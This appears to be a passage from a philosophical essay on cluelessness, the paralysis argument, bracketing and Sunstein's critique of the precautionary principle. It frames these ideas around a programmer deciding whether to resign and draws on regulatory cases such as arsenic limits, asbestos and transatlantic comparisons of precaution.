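### Reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks other cases are much harder. In what she calls complex cluelessness, there are some reasons to think one act's unforeseen effects will tend to be better and other reasons to think the alternative's will, and nobody knows how to weigh these reasons against each other. Her main example is a charity that distributes malaria bednets, whose effects on population size might be good or bad.

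The programmer's job could easily be like this. Her software makes it easy to change a rota at the last minute, which might help a parent whose child falls ill or a manager who likes to cancel shifts. Lower costs might make deliveries cheaper for people who can't leave home, or help large warehouses drive out small shops that offer better jobs. The possible benefits and harms aren't symmetrical, so she can't assume that they cancel out.

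Greaves suggests modelling this state of mind with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Suppose staying is 50 points worse than leaving on some of these assignments and 40 points better on others. The programmer then can't rank the two options, but this doesn't make them equally good. If they were equal, a pay rise worth one point would make staying better. With the pay rise, staying ranges from 49 points worse to 41 points better, so the programmer still can't rank the options.

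On the more liberal rule that Greaves discusses, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on *every* probability assignment in the set. The programmer may therefore stay or resign. A more restrictive rule forbids an act if an alternative is better on *any* assignment, so here it would forbid both. Complex cluelessness can therefore make resigning permissible, but it doesn't give her a reason to resign. Complex cluelessness also requires her to have some idea of how the harm might come about, which she didn't have when she only felt that the software must be hurting somebody.

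### The paralysis argument

She might instead break the tie by giving harm more weight than benefit. This requires a moral principle rather than evidence about the software, and many people accept one. In an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver is hurrying along a narrow path to save five people from the tide, and a person on the path can't get out of the way in time. Most people think the driver must not run that person over, even though the five will drown.

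Two asymmetries explain this verdict. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm, and they are also stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, contend that anyone who accepts both asymmetries should try to do as little as possible. (Sunstein's charge that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis is a separate one.) Their argument goes as follows:

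1. Almost anything a person does, such as driving to the supermarket, may change who is born, and so cause many deaths and prevent many others.
2. The driver can't foresee any of this, and has no more reason to expect a given harm if she drives than if she sits at home.
3. If she drives and the harm occurs, she has done it. If she sits at home and it occurs, she has only allowed it, which is less bad.
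4. Benefits don't make up for this, because bringing about a benefit is no better, or not much better, than allowing it.
5. The unforeseen effects matter more than anything she can foresee, such as getting the milk.
6. So she should stay at home, and the same reasoning applies to nearly everything else she might do.

Suppose the trip has 1,000 indirect harms and 1,000 equal benefits, and that harms she causes count double. The trip scores 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. If she stays at home, just as many harms and benefits will occur, but she only allows them, so each counts once and the score is 0. An outing with half as many effects would score −500. Doing less always scores better, and a few points for the milk make no difference. Saving a child's life doesn't help either, because everything the child later does adds to the indirect effects.

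MacAskill and Mogensen defend Step 4 against the objection that doing good should deserve extra credit, just as doing harm deserves extra blame. They imagine someone with one vial of a drug, who can use it to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. If doing good counted for much more than allowing it, she might have to save the one herself, which is plainly wrong.

Step 3 is the obvious step to dispute, because other people's choices come between the driver and any deaths, so the driver doesn't kill anyone in the usual sense. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a murderous dictator, knowing that a competitor will make the sale otherwise. Most people think the trader should refuse, although the dictator would do the killing and would get the weapons anyway. A long and obscure causal chain doesn't stop an act from counting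 as doing harm either. If a conjuror's box contains millions of unknown mechanisms, and pressing the button will leave a spectator dead, whoever presses it has done harm.

These two cases don't seem to me enough to support the argument, because in both the agent knows what the outcome will be.

The trader foresees murders and the person at the button foresees a death, but the driver foresees no specific harm. A defender of the two asymmetries could argue that other people's choices excuse an agent when she also could not have predicted them.

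Lenman's own view is close to this. He thinks people should ordinarily disregard effects that even a very conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen object that the line is hard to draw. If "unforeseeable" means "below some fixed probability", someone could ignore a risk just under the cut-off whether it might kill one person or a million. Stefánsson found a similar problem with thresholds for catastrophe. But if the threshold is lower for larger harms, people have to consider the remote effects again.

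Another reply is that the trip is fair to everyone, because before the driver sets out, no particular person is more likely to lose than to gain from it. MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to a town that buys an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever that will save more passengers. They think it would be wrong to use the ambulance, even though it might improve everyone's chance of survival. They are less sure that sitting still always counts as allowing harm. Someone who falls on top of another person in an earthquake and stays there while that person suffocates has surely done more than allow a death.

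MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion that we should sit still as absurd, and ask what people who accept the asymmetries should give up. They think the most promising way out is to try to improve the very long-run future, for instance by preventing an engineered pandemic. The intended effects are then on the same scale as the unforeseen ones, so step 5 no longer applies. But this excuses only acts that serve the long-run future, so a person would have to devote her whole life to it. Anyone who finds that too demanding has to revise the asymmetries.

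Chappell (2021), in *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, discusses a less drastic revision that David O'Brien suggested. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes harms that people intend, or use as a means, from harms that are only side effects. If the special prohibition covers only intended harms, the driver is free to buy milk. But running over the person on the path is also only a side effect of rescuing the five, so the doctrine alone doesn't forbid it. Chappell suspects that people object to that death mainly because it is so vivid, and doubts that vividness justifies giving it more weight.

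None of this helps the programmer justify resigning. If harms count double and her present job has 1,000 indirect harms and 1,000 benefits, it scores −1,000, but so does any other job with as many of each. The asymmetry favours doing as little as possible over either job. If she limits the asymmetry to intended harms, it no longer covers the harm she is worried about, since she doesn't intend to hurt anyone.

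### Effects that nobody has thought of

Greaves's stories about dictators and hurricanes are at least stories that someone can tell. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, is concerned with *unawareness*, which includes both outcomes that nobody has thought of and outcomes that people can describe only too coarsely to evaluate. The argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial, altruistic grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealized version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would rank it higher.
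2. If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no basis for expecting that idealized self to rank the act higher, lower or equal.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of every act is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring one act to another on these grounds. But DiGiovanni points out that people can still be guided by honesty or compassion, and the programmer can still refuse to be reckless towards the warehouse workers.

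Greaves answered the problem of simple cluelessness by arguing that unknown effects cancel in expectation. DiGiovanni denies that this follows from not knowing whether those effects are good or bad. When people discover a new effect, they should revise their expectations about the effects they haven't yet discovered, which then no longer cancel. A chemist who thought in 1973 that the unknown effects of CFCs were evenly balanced should have become more suspicious of those still unknown after the ozone warning of 1974.

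This doesn't quite show that the chemist was wrong in 1973. Someone with a coin of unknown bias can reasonably give heads a probability of one half, and raise it after seeing heads. But people today are more like observers who have seen many tosses of many different coins and can't agree on which are relevant. DiGiovanni adds that the effects people think of are a biased sample, because people may be more likely to think of the ones that interest them.

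DiGiovanni thinks the argument avoids the absurd conclusion that people are clueless about crossing the road, because they understand the mechanisms in everyday decisions well and have a record of success with them. They lack both that understanding and that record when they try to judge an act by all its consequences for everyone, forever.

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, published critiques of this argument in an essay competition. The competition drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The three judges, including DiGiovanni, did not change their minds significantly, and they withheld a special prize of up to $50,000.

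The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even people with very imprecise beliefs can rule some acts out. Suppose two equally credible advisers estimate the expected value of three jobs:

| | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Job X | 100 | 0 |
| Job Y | 0 | 100 |
| Job Z | 40 | 40 |
| Toss a coin between X and Y | 50 | 50 |

Neither X nor Y is better than Z according to both advisers, but the coin toss is. A person is therefore justified in preferring the coin toss to Z, so DiGiovanni's conclusion that no such preference is ever justified must be false. Thornley would choose a job that at least one adviser ranks as uniquely best, since no other option is better according to both advisers.

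A cautious person would probably pick Job Z from the three, because it does tolerably well whichever adviser is right. So Thornley's reply restores some guidance, though it isn't especially cautious. Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, called the argument neat but thought that being best according to one adviser is very weak support for a job, since the other adviser may think it terrible. Clifton also doubted that people can identify such options in real life, where there are vastly more than three.

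Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second place, argues against the rule that an act is preferable only if it comes out better under every probability assignment. Under that rule, a comparison is equally undecided whether one assignment in a hundred goes against the act or fifty do. Vinding would make preferability a matter of degree. One of the proposed measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If staying is worth between −40 and 60 and leaving between −60 and 40, the midpoints are 10 and −10, each half-width is 50, and staying is preferable to degree 20/100, or 0.2.

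This would let the programmer act on a slight lean, which is all she is ever likely to have. But she has to know where the ranges end. If she lowers the bottom of the range for staying from −40 to −100 because she can imagine something worse, its midpoint falls to −20 and leaving comes out ahead. Clifton similarly complained that the boundaries are hopelessly fuzzy. When nobody can name the harm, nothing stops the programmer from extending the range as far as she likes.

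In a shortlisted essay, *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, Ben West observes that a newly discovered consideration often consists of facts that a person already knew but had never put together. If the programmer knows that her software allows eight hours between shifts and that some staff travel for ninety minutes each way, she already has most of what she needs to name a harm.

### Setting aside the people one is clueless about

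Many people have the intuition that when some consequences of a decision are hopelessly unclear, one should base the decision on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al., 2025) develops this intuition into a theory called bracketing.

Suppose the programmer can add a limit on consecutive night shifts. She is confident that it would be good for the night staff at one warehouse, but has no idea whether it would be good or bad for anyone else. Under bracketing, she should set aside the effects on everyone else and add the limit. She doesn't have to assume that those effects cancel out.

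The theory has two forms. *Bottom-up* bracketing asks of each person whether one option is clearly better for them, drops everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the rest. *Top-down* bracketing looks for the largest groups of people for whom one option is clearly better in total, and follows their verdict if they agree. The two forms can conflict, as they do in an example that Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a pseudonymous essay that shared second place in the competition, takes from Kollin and colleagues. Set in a warehouse, it might involve two rota designs and three workers, with nobody able to put any probability on whether the busy period will come in the morning or at night:

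| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A, busy mornings | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Design A, busy nights | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Design B, busy mornings | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Design B, busy nights | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Ann is better off with design A whatever happens. Ben is better off with A only if the probability of busy mornings is above two thirds, and Cara only if it is below one third, so without an estimate of that probability, it is unclear which design is better for either of them. Under bottom-up bracketing, we leave out Ben and Cara and choose A because Ann gains one point from it. Under top-down bracketing, we consider all three together and choose B because their total is certain to be 20 with B and 11 with A.

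Choosing A violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that an option is better if its total is higher however things turn out. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down form for this reason. *Impartial Partially* defends the bottom-up form, arguing that moral reasons come from individual people. Ann can complain about B, but neither Ben nor Cara can say in advance that A is worse for them. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replied that this depends on how we identify people. If "Twiggy" names whoever would get 20 under B, then A is certain to be worse for Twiggy.

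It is hard to accept that Ann's single point should outweigh a certain loss of ten to the other two, and most managers would choose B. The example matters for diffuse harm because bottom-up bracketing can ignore a harm that is certain to fall on *somebody* if nobody knows on whom. If a product will give one worker in a thousand a serious illness and spare another worker a different illness, the theory may ignore both workers, even if the illness the product causes is much worse than the one it prevents.

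Both forms of bracketing can also rank options in a circle. Suppose there are three designs and two workers, and two sleep researchers disagree about design B's effect on Ben:

| | Ann | Ben, according to researcher 1 | Ben, according to researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Design B | 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Design C | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Between A and B, it is unclear which is better for Ben, so the effect on Ann decides and A wins. B beats C for the same reason. Between C and A, both researchers agree that C gives Ben five points more, which outweighs Ann's loss of two, so C wins. A manager who followed these rankings might pay a little to switch from C to B, a little more to switch from B to A, and then pay again to return to C. Kollin and colleagues answer that she can avoid this by planning the whole sequence of choices, and they show how to extend bracketing to rule out such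 losses.

A bigger obstacle is that people who will exist only if one option is chosen can bring cluelessness back. Clifton gives the example of Alice, who will have a happy life if an agent does one thing and will never exist if the agent does another. If never existing counts as zero welfare, Alice's interests clearly favour the first act, and bracketing has to include her. Each act may create enormous numbers of people like Alice, and nobody knows which would create more. Impartial Partially doubts that people who never exist have a level of welfare, but accepts that a life of terrible suffering would be a reason not to create someone. Clifton and DiGiovanni both liked the essay, but DiGiovanni remained pessimistic about how much guidance the best-motivated versions of bracketing would give.

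If bracketing works, it supports precaution against harms that the programmer can connect with particular people, such as the night staff. It gives her no reason to act on the feeling that the software must be hurting somebody, because she cannot identify anyone for whom leaving would be better.

### Are there more ways for things to go wrong than right?

The programmer needs either evidence that unknown effects are harmful on balance or a moral reason to give harms more weight. The moral reason faces the problem MacAskill and Mogensen describe. If it covers harms that nobody can foresee, it counts against almost everything she could do, but if she limits it to harms that people intend or can foresee, it no longer covers the harms in her case.

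The case for leaning toward caution usually starts from the idea that there are more ways for things to go wrong than right. Someone who rearranges the parts of a watch at random will almost certainly stop it, because very few arrangements work. If bodies, ecosystems and societies are like watches, a random disturbance will do more harm than good.

This is a good argument about random changes to finely adjusted systems, and a reason to be careful with a new chemical that enters the bloodstream. It is weaker for scheduling software, which somebody designed for a purpose and which customers can stop buying. A warehouse's old rota may not have been finely adjusted. If the software has been in use for ten years, withdrawing it would also disturb the warehouse.

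Counting the ways a product could do harm or good also isn't enough, because some are more likely than others. Suppose a product has nine possible harms, each with a 1% probability, and one possible benefit, with a 20% probability. If each harm or benefit has a size of 10 points, the expected harm is 0.9 points and the expected benefit is 2 points, even though there are more possible harms.

A better argument that unknown effects lean towards harm is that a firm has less reason to look for harms than for benefits, which it can advertise. By the time the programmer wonders about the unknown effects, many of the benefits are therefore already known, and the effects that remain may do more harm than good. Unions, journalists and regulators also look for harms, which reduces the lean, but they are least likely to find diffuse ones.

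Even so, most businesses have a lean of this kind toward harm. If each activity carries a small expected harm, the programmer can reduce it by moving to a job that affects fewer people, but the same reasoning would count against working for a company that makes bandages. She needs evidence that the lean toward harm is stronger in her current job than in the one she would take instead.

Such evidence could exist without anyone naming the harm. Suppose researchers had followed ten earlier scheduling products and ten accounting products for twenty years, and found that eight of the scheduling products and one of the accounting products had caused serious harms that nobody had predicted. The harms were all different, so she couldn't learn from them what her own software was doing. But if the two kinds of product had similar benefits, she would have a reason to write accounting software instead.

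## Why do critics say the principle works only when it is applied selectively?

The programmer could not decide whether to resign by asking which choice might do unknown harm, because either might. Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that governments have the same trouble even with known harms, because a strong version of the principle rules out everything they could do, including doing nothing. People who get a definite answer from it must therefore be overlooking some of the risks.

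His argument goes like this:

1. A strong version requires regulation whenever something might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive.
2. Leaving things alone might endanger health, safety or the environment, but so might regulating them.
3. The principle therefore forbids both, along with every compromise between them.
4. Yet people think it gives clear instructions, such as to ban genetically modified crops.
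5. They can think so only because they ignore the risks of following those instructions.

Sunstein asks for a minimum of scientific plausibility in step 1, so one person's unsupported theory can't trigger the principle. The argument depends mostly on step 2. A regulation can do harm by taking away something useful, as when a slow approval system keeps a good medicine from patients who need it. It can also drive people to a harmful substitute. After the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, a court pointed out that many of the likely replacements were also known to cause cancer. Choices in which guarding against one risk creates or worsens another are called *risk-risk trade-offs*.

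Regulation also costs money, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) reports estimates that one person dies for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million that regulations cost. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these figures, and researchers dispute the effect itself. But a strong version of the precautionary principle doesn't require proof of harm, so a reasonable suspicion that this spending kills people is enough for it to apply.

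### Arsenic in drinking water

In 2001, the US government was deciding whether to cut the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change was projected to save between 5 and 112 lives a year and cost a little over $200 million a year. If the estimates above are right, spending $200 million would itself cause between 4 and 29 deaths.

| Possible deaths each year | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
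|---|---|---|
| From keeping the limit at 50 | 5 | 112 |
| From the cost of lowering it to 10 | 4 | 29 |

The strong principle appears to require the lower limit if you read only the first row, because 112 people might die without it, and to forbid the lower limit if you read only the second, because 29 people might die of the expense. On balance, the change might save 108 lives or cause 24 deaths each year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the cost of cleaning the water would force some small water companies to close. Their customers would then dig wells, and in parts of the West and Midwest the natural arsenic level is 700 parts per billion or more.

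The example counts against only some cautious rules, including the one Sunstein has in mind, which considers each option separately and forbids it if it might do serious harm. Leaving the wells aside, the worst case is 112 deaths if the old limit is kept and 29 if it is lowered, so maximin favors lowering it, and the authorities can reach that answer while looking at both rows.

Sunstein considers this reply and accepts that planning for the worst case is sometimes best. But he thinks people who mean maximin should defend it by name. He also worries that maximin would direct too much money to the dangers that scientists understand least, since the less they know, the worse the worst case looks. And when more research could turn uncertainty into risk, it may be better to pay for the research than to act on the worst case, particularly if acting has dangers of its own.

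### Serious threats and unequal risks

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accuses Sunstein of attacking a straw man. It draws on Randall, who says Sunstein tacitly assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. But most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and in many historical cases the risks were far from equal.

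Sunstein's argument requires only that each side have a risk large enough to trigger the principle, not that the risks be equal. He says explicitly that he isn't claiming that the benefits of genetically modified food outweigh its dangers.

The first half is better, but a threshold doesn't always help. Steel defends the principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* but thinks this reply is inadequate, because the harm from a precaution may also pass the threshold. In the arsenic case, suppose the principle applies only to options that might kill at least 50 people a year. Keeping the old limit might kill that many and lowering it wouldn't, so the principle forbids only keeping the old limit. If the threshold is 20 deaths, the principle forbids both options, and if it is 200, it forbids neither.

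Steel also rejects an easier solution proposed by the philosopher Per Sandin. Surgeons sometimes give a patient antibiotics before an operation as a precaution against infection. Sandin suggests that only infection counts in this context, so the surgeons needn't worry that overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Steel replies that nobody has a good reason to ignore resistance when deciding how to prescribe antibiotics. Sandin's solution makes the principle consistent by leaving out a risk, which is what Sunstein says its users do. Steel instead requires precautions to be proportionate, using the consistency and efficiency tests described earlier.

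The historical evidence that acting late and acting early carry unequal risks is fairly strong. Randall, in *Risk and Precaution*, notes that people suspected asbestos of damaging health as early as 1906, but the European Union did not ban it completely until 1998–9. A Dutch study estimated that precautions in the 1960s would have saved 34,000 lives in the Netherlands alone. Evidence that industrial chemicals called PCBs were toxic dates from the 1930s, but manufacturers kept making them until the 1970s, and cleaning up contaminated sites has since cost the United States more than $50 billion. It is hard to believe that acting earlier would have done as much damage.

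However, these cases are famous because the warnings proved right. To find out how often the risks are unequal, and in which direction, researchers would also have to count the warnings that proved wrong and the precautions that did more harm than good.

Timing affects the balance too. Randall distinguishes new substances and technologies from familiar activities, such as fishing, that gradually put too much strain on a system. Scientists can test a new chemical in confinement before anyone releases it, and holding it back at that stage disrupts little. Once it is in every school and office, removing it is expensive and may be dangerous, so a choice that was once easy can become a hard trade-off between risks.

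Sunstein replies that people who compare the risks on both sides are no longer using the strong principle. They are weighing a regulation's benefits to health against its harms to health, which he favors. He accepts, for instance, that the risks of global warming may be far greater than the risks of reducing emissions. According to the encyclopedia, he is right that precautions shouldn't raise the overall level of threat, but there is no reason why a precautionary principle can't take this into account.

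By this point the two sides agree about most of the substance. Part of the remaining dispute is about whether a principle that weighs risks should still be called precautionary. The other part is about how to weigh risks when the probabilities are missing. The instruction to "weigh the risks" is not enough in that case, because maximin, minimax regret and expected value with rough probabilities are all ways of weighing, and they gave different answers for the dying lake.

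### Is the weak version trivial?

A defender could fall back on a weak version of the principle, but critics reply that this version is true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel uses the term "dilemma objection" for the combined charge that weak versions are trivial and strong ones are incoherent.

Sunstein calls the weak version of the principle a truism, but he also supplies some of the best evidence that it isn't one and is worth stating. In a 1998 survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take economically costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem. He adds that scientific doubt, some of it real and some only perceived, muted the public health campaign against tobacco, which suggests that an industry can profit from disputing the principle.

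In a further reply, summarized in the encyclopedia, Steel reads the weak version as a restriction on the methods a government may use to decide. It rules out any method that leads to inaction just because some information is missing. Suppose an agency compares the costs and benefits of controlling a chemical, but its procedure can't include a harm that has no numerical probability. Leaving the harm out in effect counts it as zero. The weak principle forbids this, so it can change the outcome even though it doesn't recommend a particular control.

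The weak version also lets the response depend on the strength of the evidence. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public about the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. This seems more useful to most people than either extreme.

Steel thinks Gardiner's restricted version of maximin is also open to the charge of triviality. Nearly every decision rule would recommend a precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe at almost no cost, so the restricted version gives little help when precautions are expensive or might not work.

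### How people come to see only some of the risks

If the strong principle forbids everything, it is odd that so many people find it helpful. Sunstein attributes this to five habits of mind that make people notice some risks and overlook others.

The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* (Sunstein, 2005) describes an experiment in which people read about an invented illness, "Hyposcenia-B", that was supposedly spreading on their campus. One group read that the symptoms were muscle aches, low energy and frequent severe headaches, and the other that they were an inflamed liver, a malfunctioning nervous system and general disorientation. Everyone imagined a three-week bout of the disease, wrote a detailed description of it, and rated their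 own chance of catching it on a ten-point scale. The first group, whose symptoms were easier to imagine, thought they were much more likely to fall ill.

Neither set of symptoms is evidence about how fast a disease spreads, so the difference is hard to justify. People behave similarly outside the laboratory. They rush to buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, then lose interest as memories fade. The Chicago heat wave of 1995 killed more than 500 people, but heat waves attract much less public concern than air travel.

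The availability heuristic should make people worry too little about harms they can't picture. Unknown harms are especially hard to picture, and diffuse harms rarely produce a memorable victim. Sunstein makes the same point about the distant effects of climate change, which people may not "see" until it is too late. The heuristic can therefore explain why a regulator fears plane crashes more than heat, but it gives no reason to think that people in general exaggerate unknown harms.

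*Probability neglect* is more drastic. Someone who relies on availability at least tries to judge how likely a harm is, whereas someone who neglects probability hardly considers it. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people imagined taking part in a study in which they might lose $20 or receive a short, painful but harmless electric shock. They then gave the most they would pay to avoid taking part. The median answers were:

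| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People offered 18 times as much to avoid the $20 penalty when its chance was 99% as when it was 1%. For the shock, they offered less than one and a half times as much. At 99%, they offered less to avoid the shock than to avoid the penalty, so they didn't regard the shock as worse. But if avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, and they offered $7. The shocks and payments were imaginary, so the exact prices don't mean much, but the contrast is large.

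Sunstein found something similar when he asked people what they would pay to reduce arsenic in drinking water. Some read an emotional description of the cancer that arsenic can cause, and others read a neutral one. A tenfold difference in the risk of death, between one in a million and one in 100,000, affected the first group's offers less than the second's.

*Loss aversion* is the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain. In the classic experiments, researchers gave some people an object, such as a coffee mug, a chocolate bar or a pair of binoculars, and compared how much they and other people valued it. The new owners valued the object far more, even though they had just received it.

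In regulation, loss aversion makes the damage from a new product look larger than its benefits. Suppose a new drug would kill 10 patients a year and save 15. An official who counts losses from the status quo double will see 20 points of harm against 15 of benefit and keep the drug off the market. Another official, who starts from a world in which the drug is already on sale, will see a ban as the loss and refuse to impose it. Loss aversion therefore explains why the principle seems to give an answer and why that answer depends on where people start.

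This may not always be a mistake. An official who refuses to approve the drug might be relying on the moral asymmetry between doing harm and providing benefits, not just favoring the status quo. Steel doubts that this asymmetry can justify the principle in public policy, because regulating is also an act and may do harm. His objection is weaker against a private person, who can often take a precaution just by stopping what she is doing, though she would still have to answer MacAskill and Mogensen's paralysis argument.

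Loss aversion often goes with a belief that nature is benign. In one survey, 85% of toxicologists disagreed that natural chemicals are generally less harmful than man-made ones, while most of the public regards natural chemicals as safer. Sunstein also cites an estimate that only 25 of the 1,265 cancer deaths a year from ionizing radiation in England came from man-made sources, so someone who applies the principle only to human interventions would miss the other 1,240.

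Regulating man-made radiation can still make sense despite those numbers, because a government can order a factory to shield its equipment much more easily than it can do anything about cosmic rays. Sunstein sees some sense in being careful with interventions in natural systems, but he objects when people treat "natural" as if it meant "safe". He lists tobacco among nature's dangers, though it is a slightly weak example because cigarettes are made in factories.

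The fifth habit, *system neglect*, is to assume that changing one part of a system will leave the rest unchanged. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a computer-simulated region with problems such as poverty, sick cattle and too little water. They could take steps such as vaccinating children, drilling wells and improving the care of cattle, and the computer calculated the consequences over several decades. Many participants, including highly educated ones, caused disasters, for example by increasing the number of cattle without realizing that the animals would overgraze the land.

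Sunstein is probably right that a strong precautionary principle would have been useless to Dörner's participants, since they faced too many risks to guard against them all. But the participants who did well seem either to have foreseen the whole set of effects or to have taken small, reversible steps. Such steps are a sensible way to be cautious about effects that nobody can list in advance, so the experiment supports this kind of precaution even though it discredits the strong principle.

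### How much the psychology proves

These experiments show that people can misjudge risks in predictable ways, but they can't show that any particular precaution is a mistake. People who fear climate change because of a vivid news report may still be right to fear it, and Sunstein thinks the facts seem to justify controls on greenhouse gases. Finding out whether a precaution is excessive requires examining the risk itself.

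Other habits of mind lead people to take too little precaution. People tend to be unrealistically optimistic, neglect the distant future and play down risks that would be uncomfortable to acknowledge, as workers in dangerous industries do when they persuade themselves that the job is safe. A defender of the principle can say that it corrects for these habits. Sunstein finds this plausible in some settings but sees two problems. First, there may be environmental or health concerns on both sides, as with nuclear power. Second, the people who would lose from a precaution may be just as easy to overlook as those who would gain. His example is poor people who might benefit from cheaper and more nutritious genetically modified food.

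Regulators can cause large losses when they overlook the side effects of a precaution. Analysts expected Europe's strict limits on aflatoxin, a natural poison that can contaminate nuts and cereals and cause liver cancer, to prevent about one death a year in the European Union, where liver cancer kills 33,000 people annually. World Bank economists estimated that the limits would reduce African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe by 64%. One death matters, but a regulator judging whether preventing it justified the limits also has to consider their effect on African farmers.

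Nuclear power is a harder case because the dangers on each side are different. Opponents think of a catastrophic accident, but a country that closes its reactors may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. The resulting deaths are scattered among people who would never think to blame the closure. Sunstein suggests that Americans find nuclear accidents easier to imagine than the French do because the United States had the Three Mile Island accident, while France has relied heavily on nuclear power without serious effects on health.

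An accident response can also guard against some harms while ignoring others. After the Chernobyl disaster, the Soviet Union moved 400,000 people away from the fallout. The radiation specialist Maurice Tubiana argued that someone should have compared the illness that the move prevented with the anxiety, depression and suicides that it might cause. He doesn't show that the Soviet authorities moved too many people, and perhaps they didn't, but they could have found out only by estimating both kinds of harm.

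But side effects can also be good. A rule that closes a coal plant to protect the climate also removes soot from the air nearby. Sunstein mentions these extra benefits only in a footnote. An analyst who looked for every hidden cost of a regulation but ignored its hidden benefits would be as selective as the activists he criticizes.

### Europe and the United States

Sunstein points out that whether Europe or the United States looks more cautious depends on the example. People who describe Europe as cautious and the United States as bold usually cite genetically modified food. Europe was also stricter about hormones in beef, but the United States was stricter about mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that people can catch from infected meat.

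To avoid relying on hand-picked examples, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, compiled a list of risks and chose from it at random. They searched for every published study of how people perceive or rank risks and found 403 lists with 11,992 entries in total. They removed risks from other parts of the world and a few that no government could sensibly regulate, such as a friend not appreciating a gift. After merging duplicates, they had 2,878 risks.

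One study took 100 risks from a larger list and scored whether Europe or the United States regulated each more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. Averaged over all the risks, it found no significant difference between the two, though there was some evidence of a modest shift toward greater European precaution after about 1990.

Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, report that Europe and the United States were equally precautionary throughout on about a third of the risks. On another fifth, one side was always stricter, with the cases split almost evenly between the two. On most of the rest, the balance changed over time, slightly more often towards Europe being stricter. In separate case studies, the team found that Europe had become more precautionary about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change. The United States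 had become more precautionary about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, tobacco smoke and terrorism. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in a summary of the team's book that shares its title, *The Reality of Precaution*, describe the overall pattern as "occasional and selective".

The political scientist David Vogel finds in *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States* that Europe and the United States have changed which risks they consider politically acceptable since the mid-1980s. In a later book, he argues that the United States was generally stricter before about 1990 and Europe afterwards, and that in some cases they swapped places. Wiener and colleagues found such a swap in only 5% of their sample. They think Vogel went wrong by studying prominent cases, which may not be typical.

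The random sample is better evidence about regulation as a whole, but it counts every risk equally, regardless of how many people are affected or how much they care. If Europe became stricter about climate change and the United States about some rare accident, the two would cancel out. Vogel could therefore be right about the risks that dominate politics but wrong about the average risk. The list is also biased, since about 70% of the entries the researchers initially kept concerned only the United States.

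Vogel and Sunstein both attribute Europe's caution partly to a series of food scandals in the 1990s, above all mad cow disease, which damaged public trust in regulators and made people more suspicious of genetically modified food. Sunstein explains this by the availability heuristic, but it could equally be ordinary learning. If officials wrongly assure the public that beef is safe, people have a reason to discount the next assurance, even about a different food.

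### Incoherent, inconsistent or self-serving

Critics who call the principle "selective" may mean that it contradicts itself, that people apply it inconsistently, or that people apply it only where it suits them. Evidence for one of these charges often doesn't support the others.

Sunstein makes a good case that the strongest versions of the principle contradict themselves. His argument depends on how the principle is worded, so it would hold even if everyone applied the principle fairly. It doesn't extend to versions that compare the risks of different options. But even a coherent version can be applied inconsistently. A government could follow Steel's version when it regulates pesticides and ignore it when it regulates cars.

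To show inconsistency, a critic must find someone who guards against only one of two risks that are similar in likelihood, severity, evidence and cost of avoidance. The transatlantic studies don't do this, because they compare how two governments treat the same risk, not how one government treats two risks. A score for which side was stricter can't settle whether Europe had good reasons to worry more about modified crops than about infected blood. Rottenstreich and Hsee's electric shock experiment comes closer, but no participant responded to both the 1% and the 99% chance of a shock.

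Sunstein calls selectivity a "conceptual inevitability", because no society can be highly precautionary about every risk. If he is right, being selective can't be a fault in itself. A town that can afford only one project may repair its dam before it inspects its playgrounds, and it would be strange to call that hypocrisy. The criticism becomes serious only if the town can't give a reason for the order, or if its reason would also have supported the opposite order.

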